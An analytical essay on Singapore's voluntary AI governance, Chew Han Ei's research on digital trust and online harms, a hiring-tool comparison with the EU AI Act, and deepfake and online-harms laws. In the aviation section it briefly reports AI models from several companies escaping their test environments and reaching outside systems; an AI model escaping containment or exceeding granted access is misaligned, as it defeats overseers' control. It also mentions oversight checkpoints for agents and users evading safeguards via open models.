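# Chew Han Ei on Singapore's approach to AI governance

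## Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks and the EU AI Act

Singapore has no general artificial intelligence (AI) statute. It governs AI mainly through voluntary frameworks, testing software and laws written for other purposes. Organisations can ignore the frameworks without legal penalty, and the government has added to them steadily since 2019. By contrast, the European Union adopted the EU AI Act in 2024, a law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher in Singapore, studies whether people affected by AI systems trust them, what harms those people encounter online, and how well they can handle AI.

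Chew is Associate Director (Impact) at Singapore Management University. He is also an adjunct researcher at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think-tank that became an autonomous institute within the National University of Singapore in April 2026, and he previously headed its governance and economy research. He holds a doctorate in media and information studies from Michigan State University. The Quello Center's *Measuring Digital Trust*, a notice for a lecture he gave there, also lists him as a co-author of *I'd Blush if I Could*, a UNESCO report best known for its criticism of voice assistants that present as young women. According to the acknowledgements, he worked on other parts of the report, leading the statistical analysis and co-writing an essay on the paradox that countries with high gender equality, such as those in Europe, have the lowest proportions of women taking advanced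 computing degrees (West, Kraut and Chew 2019).

His more recent writings on AI are mostly about harm and skill, including newspaper commentaries on everyday AI competencies (2024), on apps that make fake nude images and on AI-fuelled child exploitation (both 2025). The publication list on his page at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy contains no commentary devoted to Singapore's AI frameworks, its national AI strategy or the EU AI Act. Two colleagues, Soon and Tan (2023), took up regulation for IPS in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Chew comes closest to the subject in *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore*, where Chew, Soon and Kaur (2026) draw on Soon and Tan to describe a government toolkit of frameworks, evaluation tools and research funding. He also mentioned Singapore's national AI Missions in passing in *AI's Real Inequality Risk* (April 2026). Applying his arguments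 to these policies and laws is therefore inference.

### The Model Framework and AI Verify

The Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the Model AI Governance Framework (Model Framework) in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the framework is voluntary guidance for private organisations that deploy AI. Its two main principles are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be "human-centric". The practices it recommends are more useful, because the principles alone commit companies to very little. Under the framework, a company should give named people responsibility for its AI, decide how far a human takes part in each decision, keep track of its data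 and models, and tell customers that it uses AI and how they can object.

The step on human involvement is the most concrete. The company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then picks one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person watches and can step in, much as a driver can overrule a navigation app. With a human out of the loop, the system decides alone, which the regulators consider acceptable for uses like product recommendations in an online shop. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it may lose a customer who asks about governance and gets no answer.

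Anyone can say they follow good practices, so the obvious next problem was proof. In 2022 Singapore released AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, and IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* records the plan for an international pilot to improve it and develop benchmarks. The government made the software open source in 2023. AI Verify covers eleven governance principles in two ways. For all of them, the company works through a checklist and attaches documents as evidence. For three of them, the software also tests the model itself:

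- For fairness, it compares results or error rates between groups of people.
- For robustness, it disturbs the inputs and measures whether the outputs hold up.
- For explainability, it estimates which inputs moved the prediction.

The company runs the toolkit on its own machines and does not have to share its model or data. The resulting report gives no grade, since IMDA set no pass mark, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The company also chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap between them to accept. A report therefore shows that the system was tested and what was measured. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* presents this as evidence that can support compliance, procurement decisions and the trust of outsiders. That seems right, but it depends on the buyer reading the report and the seller sharing unfavourable results.

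The original technical tests suit conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images, but not chatbots, which produce open-ended text. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for large language models.

### Generative AI, agents and the national strategy

The same gap had opened in the guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published in May of that year, deals with models that generate text, images or other media. It has nine dimensions, and they are a mixed bag:

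- Accountability: developers, deployers and cloud providers should divide responsibility according to how much control each has.
- Data: developers should use good training data, and policymakers should clarify how privacy and copyright law apply to it.
- Trusted development and deployment: developers should follow good safety practice and disclose it in a standard form, rather like a food label.
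- Incident reporting: companies should have channels for reporting failures and fixing them.
- Testing and assurance: third parties should test models against common standards.
- Security: developers should guard against attacks specific to generative models, such as malicious prompts.
- Content provenance: watermarks and similar techniques should help people see where content came from.
- Safety and alignment research: governments and laboratories should invest in it and cooperate across borders.
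- AI for public good: access, public services, worker training and sustainability.

Much of the document is an agenda for governments and the industry as a whole. A single company can act on the items about testing or incident reporting, but it can do little about international research cooperation or whether policymakers clarify copyright, so "compliance" is the wrong word for how a company uses the document.

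The framework for agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, is more practical. AI agents plan and carry out tasks by themselves, often with access to other software, so a mistake can directly cause a wrong payment or a deleted file. IMDA asks organisations that deploy agents to limit the risk beforehand by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the tools and data an agent can reach. It also asks them to keep humans meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval, and to put technical controls in place, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Finally, organisations should tell users what the agent can do and train them. This framework also carries no penalty for ignoring it.

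Participants at a policy roundtable recognised the agentic framework as the first of its kind in the world but urged policymakers to speed up enforcement, according to AI Singapore's *2nd AI Ready ASEAN National Policy Roundtable Report* (2026). In October 2026, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How described trials of AI agents and a review of the frameworks to account for greater autonomy, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

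National AI Strategy 2.0, from December 2023, is a plan for public agencies and public money. It is often listed with these frameworks, but it contains no requests for private companies. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026) see it as a shift from individual pilot projects to a systemic approach. The strategy set out ten "enablers", including industry, research, talent, computing power, data and a "trusted environment". Governance falls under the last of these.

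In its 2026 update, the Singapore government kept all ten and set more ambitious economic goals. A National AI Council, under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, now oversees national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, sectors that produced around 40 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2025. Over three years, a separate programme is meant to help 10,000 enterprises move from experimenting with AI to using it routinely. The government also warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few firms, workers and countries pull ahead of the rest. Companies that ignore the strategy miss out on support but face no other consequences.

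The update is stricter inside the government. All public officers are to complete an AI literacy course, and refreshed guidance on generative AI sets stronger expectations on data security, accountability and oversight for riskier uses. This matters because more than 73,000 officers use Pair, the public sector's AI assistant, every month.

### The laws underneath

Companies in Singapore still face limits on how they use AI. The Tech for Good Institute describes many existing statutes on data protection, cybersecurity and online safety, and says the government continues to monitor whether it needs a general AI law. Parliament has also passed narrow laws within weeks to close urgent gaps, as it did for election deepfakes. Mondaq's *Comparative Guide* notes that sector regulators add their own guidelines where cross-sector legislation is missing. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, for instance,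 has had principles for AI in finance since 2018.

The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 is the statute that applies to most AI systems. It governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, and the Personal Data Protection Commission can fine a large offender up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore. In 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how the Act applies when a company uses personal data to build or run systems that make recommendations or decisions.

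Some of this law is meant to support AI development. Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* cites the Copyright Act 2021, which permits machine learning on copyrighted material if the developer had lawful access to it. It also cites data protection amendments that let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement, though they must first try to build the model with anonymised data. The official reasoning is that safety and innovation do not conflict. Civil Service College's *Governing AI* describes the approach as identifying the issues AI raises and then reviewing the existing toolkits, with well-calibrated controls that give responsible innovation a clear environment. The weakness of this approach is that a person whose problem isn't covered by existing statutes has to wait for someone to notice the gap.

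### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by how they are used. It bans certain practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses are legal under strict conditions. These cover AI in products that already need safety approval, plus a list of uses in sensitive areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A lighter tier requires transparency. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Other uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no new duties.

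General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because nobody can know in advance what people will use them for. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, test how well it resists attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

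Fines for banned practices run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. Authorities can also order a system off the market. The law covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union, so a Singaporean vendor with European clients cannot rely on voluntary frameworks alone. The duties phase in over several years, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk uses, so a company has to check the current timetable to know which duties already apply to it.

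*Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2026), from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, describes Singapore's approach as soft law, collaborative and focused on sectors, and the EU's as hard law, top-down and focused on risk. The difference in focus is smaller than this suggests, because Singapore's Model Framework also scales human involvement to the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies in Singapore classify the risk themselves, whereas EU legislators have already done much of that classification in the AI Act.

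### One hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applicants from their CVs. Nine hundred people apply for a post, and the recruiter interviews the 30 with the highest scores. Three of the 300 applicants with a long career gap reach the shortlist (1 per cent), compared with 27 of the other 600 (4.5 per cent). One of the people turned down is a woman who spent three years caring for her father.

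Under Singapore's Model Framework, the company would weigh the harm of a wrong rejection and probably conclude that it needs a human in the loop. It has one on paper, but a recruiter who opens only the top 30 CVs never reviews the other 870. The vendor or the company could run AI Verify's fairness tests, which could reveal that applicants with career gaps succeed at less than a quarter of the rate of the others, but only if somebody had thought to compare the two groups. Nobody has to run the tests, and no authority checks whether anyone did.

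The applicant's legal position is also weak. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, she can ask what personal data the company holds and how it has used them, and complain to the Commission if the company improperly refuses. But the right of access does not cover opinion data kept solely to evaluate someone, including their suitability for employment. A ranking score looks very much like opinion data, so she may get back little more than her own CV.

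Discrimination law is the more promising route. National guidelines already call for hiring on merit, and the Ministry of Manpower can restrict an offending employer's access to foreign workers. That is a serious threat to many Singaporean firms, but it does not compensate the applicant. The Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in January 2025, protects caregiving responsibilities among other characteristics, and the government planned to bring it into force by the end of 2027. Claims go to mediation first and then to a tribunal. However, the Act covers only decisions made on the ground of a protected characteristic, not indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others. The employer can truthfully say that the program marked her down for a gap, not for caring for her father.

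If the company were in Rotterdam, it would come under the EU AI Act. Software that filters or evaluates job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, so once those duties apply the vendor must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and register the product in an EU database. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs, and tell applicants that it is using the program on them. For hiring tools, the Act relies on the vendor's own conformity assessment, with no outside inspection before sale. In this respect the European system is closer to AI Verify than one might expect of "hard law". Unlike AI Verify, however, it lets a national authority demand the documents, fine the vendor for a breach and pull the product from the market.

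If the ranking played a part in a decision that significantly affected her, the applicant can also demand a clear explanation of its role from the employer and complain to the authority. The Act does not award her compensation, so she would have to seek it under older European law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another party draws strongly on it. European equality law also covers indirect discrimination. If women take more career breaks to care for relatives, the 1 per cent and 4.5 per cent figures become evidence of sex discrimination. Once the figures establish a presumption of discrimination, the employer has to justify its method. She could still lose if the employer shows that recent experience matters for the post.

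The applicant can use any of these remedies only if she knows that a program ranked her. The employer in Rotterdam has to tell her, whereas voluntary guidance only encourages the employer in Singapore to do so. Chew counts "redressability", meaning usable channels for complaint, correction and remedy, among the things that go with trust in institutions. He has not applied the idea to hiring software, but it is relevant here because a Singaporean company could follow the Model Framework and have a respectable AI Verify report without anyone being obliged to explain the applicant's score to her.

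## Trust, sovereignty and the choices of a small state

Chew uses the World Economic Forum's definition of digital trust, which is people's expectation that digital services and their providers will protect everyone's interests and uphold social values. A service is trustworthy if it deserves that expectation, but people can trust a bad service or distrust a good one. For example, an employer that never mentions the program it uses to rank applicants may keep the trust of those it rejects, because they have no reason to withdraw it. Their trust isn't evidence that the program works well.

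Chew, Tan and Soon (2023), in *Digital Trust and Why It Matters*, reviewed about 223 sources and found several signs of this gap. Users rarely read a privacy policy before handing over personal data, but simply seeing that one exists can convince them that the company will protect the data. In one study, people cared more about security features than about privacy statements, perhaps because they understood the features better. A Frost & Sullivan survey found that organisations overestimated users' digital trust, scoring it at 75 out of 100 when the users' average was 62. Chew has not made the comparison himself, but his evidence suggests that an AI Verify report on a vendor's website could work like the unread privacy policy and reassure customers who never open it.

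### Measuring digital trust

The review followed a rise in scam and cybercrime cases in Singapore, from about 27,000 in 2021 to about 34,000 in 2022, when victims lost nearly S$661 million. One phishing scam took at least S$8.5 million from customers of OCBC Bank, and many older people closed their accounts. Chew and his co-authors say data breaches, misinformation and online abuse have also eroded trust. The damage can spread, because people need some trust in the government before they try its digital services. Using those services then strengthens that trust, though a bad experience presumably weakens it.

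Chew and colleagues divide digital trust into mechanical trust, which depends on technology working reliably, and relational trust, which depends on other people and on shared norms about how to use technology. They list ten dimensions of mechanical trust, including cybersecurity, privacy, fairness and redressability. The terminology is muddled here, because most of the ten are qualities of a system, many of which an auditor could check without asking users what they expect.

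The measurement plan that followed in November 2023 is clearer. Chew, in *To stop the erosion of digital trust, measure it*, separates the following:

- Outcomes: what people report, such as confidence and satisfaction, and what they do, such as adopting a service and staying with it.
- System qualities: things the organisation controls, such as its target for restoring service after a cyberattack.
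- User traits: digital literacy, experience with technology and social ties, over which the organisation has less control.

Suppose an attack shuts down a public clinic's booking service for four hours one year, and another shuts it down for twelve hours the next, while the share of patients who trust the service rises from 60 to 70 per cent. A government that measured only trust would call this a success, but if it also measured recovery time, it would repair the service before spending anything on publicity. If recovery had become faster and trust had stayed flat, it would make more sense to ask whether patients had noticed.

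Adoption is a poor measure of trust when people have no alternative, as with many government services. General questions about trust are also weak measures. William Dutton of Michigan State University, whom Chew and his co-authors interviewed, advised asking about specific things like privacy and accuracy, because people's answers about trusting "the internet" often don't hold in concrete situations.

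The July 2023 review recommends that governments improve privacy practices, define online harms clearly, prepare for service outages, and make redress easier for users. It also recommends a "whole-of-nation" mindset and regional work on cybersecurity. Its main recommendations do not include an AI statute.

Chew called his framework a work in progress, and he has since reported a test of it. In a Singapore survey he summarised in April 2026, respondents' beliefs about the cybersecurity, fairness, transparency, reliability and redressability of digital systems together accounted for nearly half of the variation in their trust in institutions. That is a large share for a survey of attitudes, and people who thought the systems were secure and fair also tended to trust the institutions that run them. But the survey cannot show whether those beliefs are correct, or whether better security would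 raise trust. Chew himself warns that some users may swing between misplaced confidence and outright distrust. Detecting misplaced confidence would require comparing the survey answers with independent tests of the same systems.

### Platforms, laws and users

Chew's commentary *If we don't shape the internet, others will* appeared on CNA in February 2025, and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy republished it. It concerns online harms such as misinformation and cyberbullying, not AI statutes. Chew concludes that users share responsibility for the state of the internet.

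He first criticises the platforms for a lackadaisical approach to safety and for algorithms that often favour division. He then argues that they cannot solve the problem alone, because users also choose what to share and reward. He cites an IMDA assessment that found platforms leave many user reports unaddressed for too long, but this suggests that platforms could do more, rather than that they have reached their limit.

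Chew's second premise is that legislation will always lag behind online threats. Within a few years, harmful content went from text and images to video and deepfakes. Laws written around a particular technology do lag, but this is less of a problem for laws written around the injury, since a law against harassment can apply whatever software the harasser uses. Singapore's Parliament has also shown, with election deepfakes, that it can close a gap within weeks once it decides to.

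Chew concludes from these premises that users must act as well. He wants them to report harmful content through proper channels instead of joining pile-ons, to support the people under attack, and to choose what they watch. He spent 30 minutes turning off autoplay on his own streaming apps and says his screen time fell significantly. The advice is sensible, but Chew doesn't show that users can make up for what platforms and laws fail to do. He compares the decline of online discussion to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by overusing it. In the usual version of that story, individual restraint fails because everyone else carries on, which is why people so often turn to common rules.

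In the same commentary, Chew calls for stronger content moderation and "agile legislation", so it would be wrong to cite it as a case for leaving AI to voluntary frameworks. Its argument is also hard to apply to many AI systems, because a job applicant has no setting that stops an employer's program from ranking her, whereas a social media user can switch off autoplay.

### What Singapore can and cannot control

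Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the data, technology and rules its digital life depends on, though Soon, Mak and Chew (2023) found no agreed definition in about 350 sources. Their paper, *Digital Sovereignty*, is mainly about what happens to Singapore when other states pursue it. It describes Singapore as a small state that lacks strategic weight and has "limited control over international trends".

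One such trend is the spread of national rules for the internet. A count they cite found 71 regulatory developments in the first quarter of 2020 and 217 in the first quarter of 2022. Many governments now have data localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. A Singaporean company that expands abroad may then have to pay for local servers and staff. These rules also make crime harder to investigate, because at least 90 per cent of scams in Singapore originate overseas and the evidence may be held abroad. A country with strict localisation can receive information from Singapore while its own law bars it from sending any back. The extreme outcome is a "splinternet", in which national or regional networks no longer connect.

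Singapore does control its own rules, and it has not imposed a general localisation requirement. Soon and colleagues recommend further measures at four levels:

- Individuals: more effective campaigns to make people careful with personal data.
- Organisations: digital support matched to the needs of smaller firms, and incentives to protect and share data.
- The country: national cybersecurity metrics, more women in science and technology, and a system for classifying data that crosses borders.
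- The region: cooperation within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on cybersecurity, cybercrime and data protection law.

At the regional level, Singapore can only persuade. In a May 2024 commentary, Soon, Chew and Mak made the same point, urging Singapore to use ASEAN negotiations to bring members' data rules closer together.

Singapore also depends on foreign hardware, and it can negotiate over the rules governing its sale but cannot set them. In November 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), the United States introduced restrictions and licensing requirements on the sale of advanced chips to Singapore. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, promised that legitimate businesses would keep their access.

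A small state has some room to make its AI rules binding. Singapore has little power to make an American laboratory retrain a model, and a strict law might persuade some foreign companies to launch their products elsewhere. But it can tell a hospital, bank or employer in Singapore what to check before using the model, much as it already tells them how to handle personal data. Singapore's size is therefore a reason to be cautious about regulating foreign developers, but a much weaker reason to keep the rules voluntary for local users of AI. This is an inference from the review, which is about data and the internet rather than AI governance.

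### Arguments over the light touch

The government's first argument for voluntary rules is that they are flexible. At Davos in January 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong responded to a suggestion that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about AI. He said the country had an elaborate code of conduct and a "very light touch in terms of regulation", which left room to adapt as the technology changed.

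In October 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) also told Parliament that broad existing statutes cover many AI risks, and it named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. As the hiring example showed, however, the Workplace Fairness Act leaves out indirect discrimination.

The best argument against legislating now is that a law requiring companies to pass a test will mostly produce paperwork if nobody knows how to test a model properly. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, an MP asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. But some duties don't depend on technical standards. For example, an employer can already tell applicants that it uses a program to rank them.

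In May 2026, the MP Patrick Tay asked for a duty of that kind, along with risk assessments, human oversight and penalties. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) begins by saying that the government is monitoring the trend and that countries have taken different approaches. That is true, but it is not a reason to prefer one approach to another.

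In the Issues in Science and Technology article that recounts Gan's remarks, Manoj Harjani credits Singapore with real influence over international AI governance but doubts that its approach can deal with the serious risks, especially to safety and security. He describes three challenges. First, Singapore has to stay open to both American and Chinese technology while the two countries close themselves off from each other. Second, it has to manage the social costs of digitalisation at home. DBS, the country's largest bank, planned to cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years and create 1,000 AI-related jobs, and nobody knows how many of the displaced workers could do the new jobs. Third, attackers can fool AI systems, such as the face recognition that controls entry to a building.

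The last challenge is the hardest for a voluntary system because a company that skips an expensive security test saves the full cost, while its tenants or customers bear much of the risk. Good guidance helps companies that want to be careful but does little about the others. Harjani expects Singapore to find it hard to keep its relaxed approach, though he does not demand an AI Act. He notes that the country's leaders have avoided the debate about superintelligence and focused on problems they can deal with now.

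Jason Grant Allen, who directs the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, replied a few months later in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He sees the light touch as "a political and economic settlement" that helps capital and technology flow through Singapore and lets private companies build the infrastructure, rather than as a neutral choice. He also rejects the account of history behind it, in which private innovation needs protection from the state. American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy helped to create the AI industry, and Singapore's government invested heavily in the country's place in that industry. He suggests that Singapore may need to harden its rules sector by sector as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale.

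A settlement can still benefit a country, and Singapore has done well out of attracting foreign companies. Allen's argument doesn't show that this settlement is bad, but it does mean that the government has to defend its light-touch approach as a policy with winners and losers. The losers include people who are harmed by an AI system's mistakes and have no contract with the company that runs it.

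### Aviation rules and public opinion

The government's tone changed during 2026. In its updated AI strategy, it promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and in July the MP Alex Yeo asked what would count as necessary. A later reply from MDDI lists the factors as how an organisation deploys the technology, what harms may arise, and how well existing measures work. These are reasonable, but they include no threshold, so a company cannot tell from them when the government would impose a binding rule.

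In September Teo went further, comparing AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations govern aircraft, airspace and airports. In a LinkedIn post reported by Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she argued that neither passengers nor crew would board without these rules. She expects AI to need "similar set-ups" in time. The post came after AI models from several companies escaped their test environments and gained access to outside systems, and after some industry leaders called for slower development.

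The comparison with aviation supports going further than the measures Teo cited: AI Verify, the Model Frameworks, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and international research cooperation. Aviation rules are mandatory. An airline cannot decline an inspection, and a regulator can ground its planes. This is also why passengers can reasonably trust an aircraft they don't know how to inspect. AI differs from aviation in one way that strengthens the case for regulation, which is that people can choose not to fly but often have no say in whether an AI system assesses them.

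A week later Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, set out an international agenda. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan wants countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply, and how to share information about failures, without all adopting the same regulation. Singapore had also joined over 20 other states in endorsing an appeal by the leaders of Finland and Norway to keep the most advanced AI models under control. Agreements like these suit a small state, which gains more from shared rules than from trying to impose its own. Tan compared the country's AI ambitions with its success as a financial centre, where companies from around the world operate with confidence. But Singapore's banks need licences and answer to a strict regulator, so binding rules have not prevented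 that success.

By October, Teo considered AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), she pointed out that malicious users can get around them by switching to openly available models. Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tougher measures for the riskiest uses.

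There is some evidence about what the public would support. In *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, Cayabyab and Trajano (2026) analysed a May 2024 online survey of 1,014 residents aged 21 and above, a sample that closely matched the national population. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), where both researchers work, published the study in May 2026. They used a questionnaire to measure "ethical engagement", meaning how much people consider values and the effects of their actions on others. People with higher scores knew more about AI, used it more often, and gave more support to its development, use and regulation. The link with support for regulation was the strongest.

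Older people used AI less and knew less about it, but supported regulating it more. People with more education and higher incomes, who knew AI better, also gave regulation more support, so fear of the unfamiliar is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The results do not show what share of Singaporeans want an AI statute, and someone who favours "regulation" may be content with existing laws. Ethical engagement is also self-reported, and people who like to describe themselves as responsible may like to endorse policies that sound responsible.

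Cayabyab and Trajano recommend enforceable safeguards for high-impact AI in the public sector, particularly in social services, healthcare and law enforcement. Stricter duties would apply to riskier systems, and people would be able to contest decisions. Agencies could also publish plain-language impact statements and undergo regular independent audits. The proposal resembles the EU's tiers of risk but would apply only to public bodies, so a private company's hiring program would still not be covered.

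## When specific harms call for law

Chew has not asked for a general AI law, but he does ask for binding rules when he can identify a specific harm and the product that causes it. In *Deepfake nude apps are ruining lives* (The Straits Times, January 2025), he wrote that "undressing apps", which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, have no legitimate purpose and that app stores must remove them. The commentary appeared two months after news broke that police were investigating fake nudes of Singapore Sports School students, which classmates had made and shared.

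### Nude-image apps and child exploitation

Chew wants search services to drop these apps from their results, demote them or attach warnings. He wants platforms to invest in finding and removing fake images. He also wants the state to penalise platforms and developers that enable the harm, and to explicitly criminalise creating or sharing AI-generated sexual images of minors. He supports a complaints agency that victims can use without going to court, and a rehabilitation scheme for young offenders. Because many of the apps come from abroad, he suggests common ASEAN standards for monitoring, reporting and removing them.

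In the same commentary, he argues that outright bans will not be enough. Developers can move to unregulated sites, many hosts are outside Singapore's jurisdiction, and detection tools lag behind image generators. He made a similar point a year later, after X's chatbot Grok had generated images of women and children in transparent bikinis and three Southeast Asian governments had blocked it. "Evidence so far suggests bans often displace harm," he told Lee for *Deepfake nudes inflict real harm despite being fake* (2026). Users in Malaysia and Indonesia could reportedly still reach Grok through X, which neither country had blocked.

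Displacement is rarely complete, though. A teenager who would try a free app from an official store may not bother to look for a Telegram bot, and Chew gives no figures on how many users persist. His evidence supports doing more than banning the apps, but it doesn't justify leaving them in the stores. Grok is a harder problem for his argument because a general image generator has many legitimate uses. A law for such tools has to specify what safeguards they need, which is more difficult than banning an app that does only one thing.

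Chew, Lim and Soon (2025) explain in *The AI-fuelled child exploitation crisis is global* why national law is insufficient even where everyone agrees that the conduct is criminal. An international operation had just taken down Kidflix, a dark web platform with 1.8 million users. Europol reported 79 arrests and about 1,400 suspects, fewer than one user in a thousand. A separate operation in Asia led to more than 400 arrests, including 21 in Singapore. Singapore can prosecute those 21 men, but it needs other governments to pursue producers and hosts abroad.

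The three researchers therefore call for updated laws, shared enforcement and more accountability for platforms, including moderation that works in Southeast Asian languages. They want synthetic abuse material treated as seriously as other abuse material, and cite the case of a South Korean man jailed in 2023 for making and distributing it. They do not specify which laws should change or which treaty should govern shared enforcement.

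### What the public thinks is severe

In a later and more detailed study, *Online Harms in Singapore* (2025), Chew, Soon and Kaur examined which harms Singaporeans consider severe and what they want done about them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information funded the work. SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit that supports victims and had Chew on its board, conducted the interviews.

The researchers reviewed 21 regulations and the rules of 21 platforms, then held ten focus groups with 79 people. SG Her Empowerment interviewed 12 victims and eight people who support victims, such as lawyers and counsellors. Finally, in March 2025, the researchers surveyed 600 citizens and permanent residents aged 17 and over. The survey was online and in English only, so it probably missed some of the people who find reporting hardest.

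Each respondent saw twelve sets of four harms and chose the most and least severe in each set. This forces people to make trade-offs, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything serious. A harm's score is the number of times people chose it as most severe minus the number of times they chose it as least severe. Voyeuristic or intimate images recorded without consent came first by a long way:

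| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Intimate images recorded without consent | 578 |
| Promotion of dangerous behaviours | 335 |
| Targeted harassment | 292 |
| Doxxing (publishing someone's personal details) | 180 |
| Misuse of inauthentic material, including deepfakes | –291 |
| Statements instigating disproportionate harm, such as "cancel" campaigns | –475 |

The survey left out child sexual exploitation, because 67 of the 79 focus group participants had already placed it among their top three.

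Sexual deepfakes belong partly in the first row and partly in the fifth, so the scores don't show how seriously people take them. Women ranked misuse of inauthentic material 11th of the 16 harms and men ranked it 15th. The researchers say respondents also named deepfakes as a severe harm in their open-ended answers, but this is weaker evidence than the ranking.

When asked about 16 remedies, 79.3 per cent of respondents thought it would be very or extremely helpful for the law to hold perpetrators accountable, and 77.0 per cent said the same of faster removal by platforms. The figure was 65.7 per cent for transparency reports from platforms and 62.9 per cent for public education in creative formats, the lowest-rated remedy. Because each remedy had majority support, these results are of limited use to a government choosing among them, though respondents tended to rate legal remedies above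 education.

Chew and colleagues recommend minimum standards for how quickly platforms respond, plain multilingual guidance for victims, and rehabilitation for some offenders. For crimes that cross borders, they suggest starting with scams, child abuse content and non-consensual sexual images, where countries' definitions are already similar. They cite the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, as a model for collecting evidence and giving legal assistance.

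Their boldest recommendation is an explicit offence of deepfake pornography that does not require "proof of intent or awareness of harm", a phrase the working paper leaves ambiguous. It could mean that prosecutors need not prove a wish to hurt the victim, which would sensibly remove the excuse that the picture was a joke. It could also mean that they need not prove intent at all, in which case the offence could apply to someone who forwards a video without realising it is fake.

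### Singapore's online harms laws

Singapore has passed so many laws on online harms that even people who work with them can lose track. Chew, Soon and Chia (2025), in *Borrowing Berlo*, sort them using David Berlo's 1960 model of communication, which follows a message from sender to receiver. They add a fifth category for feedback:

- Sender: laws against the person doing the harm, such as the Protection from Harassment Act 2014, which covers stalking and doxxing.
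- Message: laws about content, such as the 2019 act on online falsehoods.
- Channel: laws about platforms, such as the foreign interference act, which the government used in July 2024 to make five platforms block 95 accounts.
- Receiver: protection for victims, including court orders and compensation.
- Feedback: oversight, such as the annual safety reports that large social media services must submit to IMDA.

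As intended, the scheme makes the purpose of each law easier to explain. It is less useful to a victim deciding where to go, because many of the laws appear under several headings. The fit is also awkward at times, as with the falsehoods act, where the researchers have to count the government minister as the receiver.

Under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, the government can issue directions to any online service, organisation or individual if it reasonably suspects that online activity is linked to a listed offence, such as drug dealing or incitement to violence (Koh, 2026, *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*). For scams and malicious cyber activity, it can act even if it suspects that someone is only preparing the offence. A direction can order the recipient to stop communicating the content to people in Singapore, and the government can also order internet providers and app stores to restrict access.

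The Act also lets the authorities order platforms to take preventive measures against scams. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated senior officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. In November, Apple and Google received directives about fake government messages.

The 2024 ban on election deepfakes is much narrower. During an election period, nobody may publish realistic digital content that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something, and platforms that fail to comply face financial penalties. Chew and colleagues had no enforcement case to cite in July 2025, two months after a general election. The ban may have deterred people, or few may have planned to make such content.

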